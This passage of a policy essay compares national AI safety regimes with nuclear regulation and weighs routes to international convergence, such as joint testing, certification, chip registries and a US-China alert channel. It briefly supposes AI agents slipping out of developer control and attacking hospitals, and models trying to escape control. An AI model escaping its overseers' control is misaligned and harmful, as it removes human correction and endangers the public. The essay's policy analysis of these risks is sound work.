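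Opponents of AI also have no close equivalent to a reactor site that they can occupy or challenge in court. The nearest is a data center. According to Ortutay and Sanders, data centers became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, and some local opponents have won. In September 2025, Google withdrew its plan for a large data center in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was due to vote on it. But a company can build elsewhere, and people in Indianapolis can still use its models, so stopping one data center is more like moving a reactor to another province than ending a nuclear program.

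Officials hold most of the power to stop an AI model itself. Germans and French people who distrust a model have to persuade the European Commission, or find a national authority that can act under another law. South Koreans can put pressure on an elected president, whose ministry enforces the AI law. People in China can complain, but they can't vote out the government that approves the chatbots. Americans have the most ways to act, since they can turn to Congress, 50 state legislatures and the courts. They are also among the most worried about AI, so opposition seems most likely to change the rules in the United States.

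### Who regulates, and who overrules them?

Governments separated nuclear regulators from promoters mostly after something had gone wrong. Before that, the officials who wanted nuclear power to succeed also decided whether it was safe.

AI regulation is still at this earlier stage in most of the five countries. South Korea's science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act and also runs the contest for a national model, as a science ministry there once both promoted and regulated nuclear technology. The European Commission supervises frontier developers, and in 2025 announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centers for training AI. The US Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's models, also promotes American AI exports. China's internet regulator does less to promote the industry, but it answers to the Communist Party's leaders, who want China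 to lead in AI.

None of the five has an AI regulator as independent as the NRC used to be, so differences in independence can't explain much of the variation in their rules today. They could explain more later if one government creates an independent regulator after an accident and another keeps its own under a minister, because the two regulators might then make different decisions from the same evidence about a model.

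The federal government and the states are already in conflict over AI regulation in the United States. Federal law left the radiation safety of reactors to the national regulator, so states could block a plant only on other grounds, such as cost. Congress has passed no such law for frontier AI, and California and New York have passed their own safety laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers can't be sure which state rules will survive, much as utilities in the 1970s couldn't be sure what regulators would require by the time a plant was finished.

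The EU settled more of this in advance by putting the Commission in charge of general-purpose models under its AI Act, so the German states can't delay a model as they delayed reactors. Other laws leave some room for local action. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent users' data to China, and asked them to consider blocking it. But that was enforcement of privacy law, which doesn't cover most of the dangers of a frontier model.

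Federalism gave opponents of reactors openings in both the United States and Germany. In AI, it is a strong cause of different rules in the United States but a weak one in Germany. It also matters little in South Korea and China, where AI rules come mainly from the national government, and in France, where they come mainly from the European Union.

### Who gets the blame for an accident?

A nuclear accident in one country changed policy in others when people in those countries concluded that their own reactors could fail too. After Chernobyl, many West Germans drew that conclusion. French officials could present the accident as the failure of a Soviet design, and the French program continued. The effect of an AI accident will similarly depend on whether people blame a company, a country or the technology.

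So far, authorities have mostly blamed individual companies. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information, while its competitor Waymo kept operating. The US government's June 2026 order also applied only to Anthropic's models, although other models reportedly had the same weakness.

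A developer's nationality can also affect how governments respond to its AI. In February 2025, South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, and the privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended for about two months. Officials were concerned about how DeepSeek handled personal data and about transfers of that data to China. It is hard to say how much DeepSeek's Chinese origin mattered, because Italy had stopped the American ChatGPT on privacy grounds two years earlier. But a government that already distrusts China may well see an accident with a Chinese model as a Chinese problem and take less interest in similar faults in American models.

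In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj fears that a large accident, such as the failure of a power grid or a city's water supply, would hurt all the biggest AI companies. Bhardwaj calls them "hostages of one another." The same fear led American utilities to set up INPO and take an interest in each other's safety, and Bhardwaj thinks the AI companies could learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself.

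AI companies share that interest only if the public treats them alike. After a minor incident, customers may switch to a competitor, which then has little interest in helping the first company improve. After a disaster that killed many people, Americans might not care much which company was responsible, because most of them already think that AI in general is developing too fast.

It may also be unclear who was responsible. Suppose a German company downloads a Chinese model, an American contractor removes some of its safeguards, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital in Lyon. French voters could blame the model's developer, the company, the contractor, the criminal, or the government that let hospitals rely on weak security. Nuclear law usually makes the plant's operator legally liable whoever caused the accident, often with a limit on the amount and compulsory insurance. AI has no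 general rule of this kind. The EU withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but its revised rules on defective products will cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026.

Accidents could therefore become one of the strongest causes of divergence, but the incidents so far have been too small to show how a government would respond to an AI accident as serious as Chernobyl.

### Rivalry over capability

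Countries competed to sell reactors, but a new power plant in China didn't make France less secure. Advanced AI can help a country with hacking, military planning and scientific research, including research on better AI. Governments therefore care much more about who has the best models than they did about who had the best power reactors.

American officials often describe this rivalry in terms of nuclear weapons. In 2024, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI, and the following year Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. The public seems less concerned, since slightly under half of Americans rate competition with China as a high priority for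 AI policy.

American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Foreign Affairs. But computing power is only one ingredient in AI, and the gap between the two countries' best models may be much smaller. The American lead in computing power may therefore not give Washington time for stricter safety checks.

Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, modeled rivals racing to develop risky technologies and found that spending on safety can increase the overall risk. Suppose a company believes that its new AI model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so it holds the model back. A new safeguard then cuts the chance to 4%. Because a competitor is close behind, the company now releases the model, which raises the risk to the public from zero to 4%. The study also suggests that races are especially dangerous when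 the competitors are closely matched.

Rivalry affects the five countries differently. The United States and China have the most to lose by falling behind. France, Germany and South Korea worry more about depending on foreign models, which helps to explain why France and South Korea support domestic ones. Governments may also keep dangerous test results secret from their rivals, so regulators in different countries would judge similar models on different evidence. Nuclear operators from rival countries could inspect each other's plants because little of what they saw was a military secret.

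However, countries can adopt safety rules while competing. China competes with the United States and still requires approval before the public launch of AI systems, though it is mainly worried about content. The EU adopted binding rules while trying to catch up.

AI also differs from nuclear power in who pays for strict rules. When Germany tightened its reactor rules, German utilities and their customers paid most of the cost. Strict European AI rules fall largely on foreign companies, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, while Europeans get much of the protection. A country with no leading developer therefore has less to lose from strict rules, unless the companies respond by keeping their best models out of its market. The United States has more to lose, because its own companies bear the cost.

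### How strong is each cause?

The ratings below show how strongly each cause is likely to make national AI safety regimes diverge. A cause rated weak may still matter for safety in other ways.

| Cause | What it depended on in nuclear power | Strength in AI | Evidence for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Private investors unwilling to pay for reactors | Weak; moderate in China and South Korea | Good: investors fund most leading developers, though state support varies |
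| Standard design | Savings from building costly plants in series | Weak, but a serious source of shared faults | Good on cheap copying; only one large shutdown so far |
| Public distrust | Opponents with the power to block plants | Moderate in the United States; weak elsewhere for now | Fair: AP-NORC and Pew Research Center measure worry, not the ability to stop a model |
| Regulator independence | Governments willing to give up control | Weak today, could grow | Fair: regulators remain close to promoters or political leaders in all five countries |
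| Federalism | States or courts able to delay a plant | Strong in the United States; weak in the other four | Good: state laws and the federal challenge to them already exist |
| Accidents | People blaming the technology and able to act | Uncertain, possibly strong | Poor: no AI accident has been large enough to test it |
| Rivalry over capability | Little role in civil nuclear power | Strong in the United States and China; moderate elsewhere | Fair: clear in official statements, harder to separate from other motives |
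| Foreign developers | Little role, since domestic owners and customers paid for strict rules | Moderate to strong | Fair: it fits the EU's stricter rules, but South Korea's are mild |

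## How far could national AI safety regimes converge, and by what routes?

Rivalry between the United States and China, and disputes over who may regulate, are likely to keep national AI rules different. But countries can keep their own laws and still agree on much, as the members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety did. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed five routes to agreement on AI: shared principles, shared tests, recognition of each other's approvals, agreements among developers and a binding treaty.

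### Summits, a UN panel and a new organization in Shanghai

Shared principles are the easiest place to start, because a government can sign a declaration without changing any law. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that governments should work together on the risks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable.

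Later summits paid less attention to safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. The United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI.

No summit has created anything like the nuclear convention's review meetings, at which governments answer each other's written questions. The closest equivalent is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7, in which companies, rather than governments, describe how they manage risk.

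In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel summarizes the evidence about AI but may not prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can write its reports without American support, but most of the companies it will cover are American.

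The earlier Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada initiated, suggests how such work can go wrong. According to *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023), the first Trump administration insisted on a clause that kept the partnership from developing "high-level AI norms or policy", and the steering committee took this to mean that the experts couldn't study governance at all. At the first two annual meetings, the experts sat in the audience, cut off from the governments they were supposed to advise. At the 2022 meeting in Tokyo, delegates spent much of their time trying and failing to persuade one member to let another country join. Bryson was one of the experts, so this is a frustrated insider's account. But the UN panel could have the same trouble unless governments bring it questions they need answered.

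China has founded its own organization. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more soon joined. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, but not the United States, France, Germany or South Korea.

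WAICO's three priorities are helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. None involves members examining each other's safety rules. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. If they do, their requirements will become more alike but may move further from Europe's.

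### Ten institutes try to run the same test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) connects government AI institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany takes part only through the EU, and China is not a member. The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

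If the institutes measured models in the same way, each could use the others' results, but matching their methods is difficult. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a test computer. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report 65%. Both figures are correct, but someone comparing the reports would think they were about different models.

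The network has run three joint exercises to find such differences:

- In November 2024, members tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages. They used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published what it had learned about running tests together, and paid less attention to the model's results.
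- The second exercise, which NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The institutes put over 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, from French to Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automated grader didn't always agree with human reviewers.
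- The third exercise was about agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Here too, the institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in how the agents scored.

The United States helped lead the first exercise, but it is the only member missing from the participant lists for the second and third.

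The network completed its first common guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, score every model by the same criteria and check automated grades against human judgment. Evaluators may prompt each model differently, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model can hide what it can do.

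The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This work matters more for safety, but secrecy will hinder it. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details, such as biological or hacking questions, that could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. This is sensible, but it means foreign regulators would have to take the most important results partly on trust. National interests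 could also cause trouble. NIST (2026), the American agency that houses the US institute, says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

China takes part in formal standards bodies, which gives them one advantage over the network. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI with American and Chinese members. In December 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization should manage its AI. A company can get a certificate for following it, but the standard sets no limit on what a model may do.

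The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but they are late, which is one reason the EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses. The standards mainly cover those uses, and the code of practice serves a similar purpose for frontier models.

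### Certifying countries instead of models

A regulator might accept foreign approvals more readily if someone had checked the foreign regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, by examining whether their laws and enforcement met a common standard. Member countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them. Military AI would be exempt.

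Aviation already has something similar. The American aviation regulator rates other countries' regulators against international safety standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until September 2023, when Mexico regained the top rating. The restriction applied even to airlines whose planes may have been safe, which gave them a reason to press their government for better supervision.

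Nobody certifies countries' AI rules yet. The closest precedent is from late 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But neither institute could block a release, so neither government had made a release decision that the other could recognize.

The same obstacle blocks certification more generally. The EU and South Korea both require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, so they could plausibly accept each other's paperwork. The US government has no such law for a certifier to examine. If the United States failed certification, Europe would be very unlikely to stop importing American AI, because so many of its companies depend on it. The threat of an import ban would work best against small countries, but they have few frontier developers. A ban would also be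 hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to help design part of a car.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes an international agency that would harmonize and monitor national rules. Only countries certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods in the main nuclear export regime has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Exporters could therefore cut off an uncertified country more reliably than in nuclear trade.

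The United States already restricts chips to protect its lead. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best AI chip that China may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is ordering few of them as it tries to develop its own. To make certification attractive to China, the United States would have to offer chips it now withholds, and that offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve.

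### Agreements among developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical guidance, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Unlike INPO in the American nuclear industry, it doesn't send inspectors to its members. It also has no Chinese members. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made their own safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance.

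OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on November 30, 2026. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

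perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word of a text before seeing it, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and N is the number of words. Real models predict word fragments. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

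Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company near the limit could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

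Perplexity is also an odd way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans, though the models were much worse than people at most kinds of work. A perplexity limit would therefore need support from other evidence about what a model can do.

Two competitors are arguing in public about how to measure a limit, which is progress, but they have not agreed on a limit. They would need a way to check each other's figures, and an agreement to hold back products could break antitrust law unless the government permitted it. Such an agreement would also do little to restrain Chinese developers, who could keep going while the American companies waited.

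### From an alert channel to a treaty

Only governments can make limits binding, and few would sign a treaty without a way to catch cheats. Belfield suggests building up to such a treaty in stages. The international network would run joint tests and grow, governments would use the AI summits to develop safeguards, and an agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centers. The network exists and has run tests, but the summits have moved away from safety.

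The largest training runs may be hard to hide. According to Belfield, such a run could need about 5 gigawatts of electricity in 2030, as much as a city of a million people. Belfield also suggests a registry of advanced chips, with random audits. If a company had secretly moved 5% of its registered chips to another site, inspectors who asked to see 100 chips chosen at random would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had moved only 1%, the chance would fall to 63%, and inspectors would need to check about 500 chips to be as confident as in the first case.

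The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the plan much less attractive. Counting chips also doesn't tell an inspector what the chips are computing.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Starting with the tools makes sense, because no government is likely to accept a limit it can't check.

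The United States and China are not yet negotiating anything so ambitious. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements of the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical. The main difference was that Washington wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI".

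Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, AsiaOne reported, he instead emphasized that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns military operations rather than the safety of commercial models, and it is hard to see how either side could check that the other was keeping it.

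The AI alert channel is the most practical result so far. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident if the radiation could matter to another country. It also lists what the report must contain. The AI channel has no comparable published rules. As of mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese company lost control of an agent that then attacked American hospitals, it isn't clear who would call whom, or how soon.

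The two presidents also want different things. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The countries still disagree over chips and export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies another obstacle, arguing that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

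MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend limiting the talks to an exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and leaving out export controls. This narrow scope would make an early result more likely, but it would also rule out the kind of bargain Belfield has in mind, in which a country accepts supervision in return for chips.

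### Should every country have the same rules?

SeokKi Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) takes the IAEA's nuclear safety standards as a model for common AI norms. Cha argues that such norms would reduce the discrepancies between national rules and make them more effective. Under this proposal, many kinds of stakeholders would help write the norms and update them as the risks changed. Not everyone thinks that uniform rules would make AI safer, however.

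Common rules would keep developers from moving to the country with the weakest ones, and would save companies from preparing different documents for each regulator. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mostly Chinese group of experts, also treats fragmentation as a problem and calls for a system centered on the UN. It reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects greater press interest in AI.

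Backovsky and Bryson summarize critics' arguments against using the IAEA as a model. The critics say that governments took more than a decade after Hiroshima to found the agency and mostly improved nuclear rules in response to crises. They also say that American efforts to contain nuclear technology reduced the risks more than cooperation did, and that AI can go wrong in less predictable ways. Backovsky and Bryson accept most of this history but still consider the IAEA one of the most successful international organizations, and they see nothing wrong with learning from mistakes.

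Cha takes the agency's safety work as a model, so the unpredictability of AI is the most serious of these objections. Nuclear standards draw on decades of experience with reactors and on well-understood physics. Engineers can estimate how high a flood a plant should withstand, but nobody can calculate how often a new AI model will try to escape its developer's control. If governments wrote a detailed standard now, they might all require the same wrong test.

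Suppose any test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a new model. If five countries use the same test, there is a 20% chance that all of them will miss it. If they use five unrelated tests, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. Real tests have too much in common for the difference to be that large. Using different tests helps only if the country that finds the problem tells the others and they act on it.

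Governments can also learn what works by having different rules. The EU usually expects outside evaluators, California relies on publication, and China tests chatbots before launch. Researchers could compare the results in a few years, but only if all three governments had recorded incidents in the same way.

A reasonable compromise would be for countries to share definitions, measurement methods and incident reports, and to agree on minimum duties that any country could exceed. Each country could then add tests and set its own thresholds. One danger is that a minimum can turn into a maximum. Some bills before the US Congress would do this by overriding stricter state laws.

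### How far each route could go

These judgments use the three degrees of convergence: principles, requirements and decisions. "Allies" here means the United States, the EU and South Korea.

| Route | Among allies | Between the United States and China | What would change this judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Principles, largely reached | Principles, but only in general terms | Regular meetings at which governments question each other's AI rules |
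| Shared tests and standards | Requirements for how to test, within a few years | Principles of testing, perhaps requirements for a narrow risk such as cyberattacks | A joint test of agents that includes the United States, or one that includes China |
| Mutual recognition | Decisions on narrow matters, mainly between the EU and South Korea | None | A regulator clearing a model on the strength of a foreign evaluation |
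| Agreement among developers | Requirements, among the leading American companies | Principles | A measure of capability that outsiders can check, or a Chinese company signing the same agreement |
| Binding agreement | Requirements, if Congress passes a frontier AI law | Requirements for reporting incidents; limits on training are unlikely for now | Published thresholds for alerts, or a successful trial inspection of a data center |

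The estimates for allies depend heavily on the United States. If Congress gave a regulator the power to block models, regulators in Brussels and Seoul could recognize its decisions, and it would have a reason to want theirs. If the United States left the testing network, the other members could still agree on methods but might lose access to the newest American models.

The way the United States and China use the alert channel would be the best evidence of how far they could converge. A prompt warning about an embarrassing failure, with enough technical detail for the other side to protect itself, would justify more optimism than another declaration. If one government hid a serious incident and the other found out, even the modest estimates in the table would be too high.
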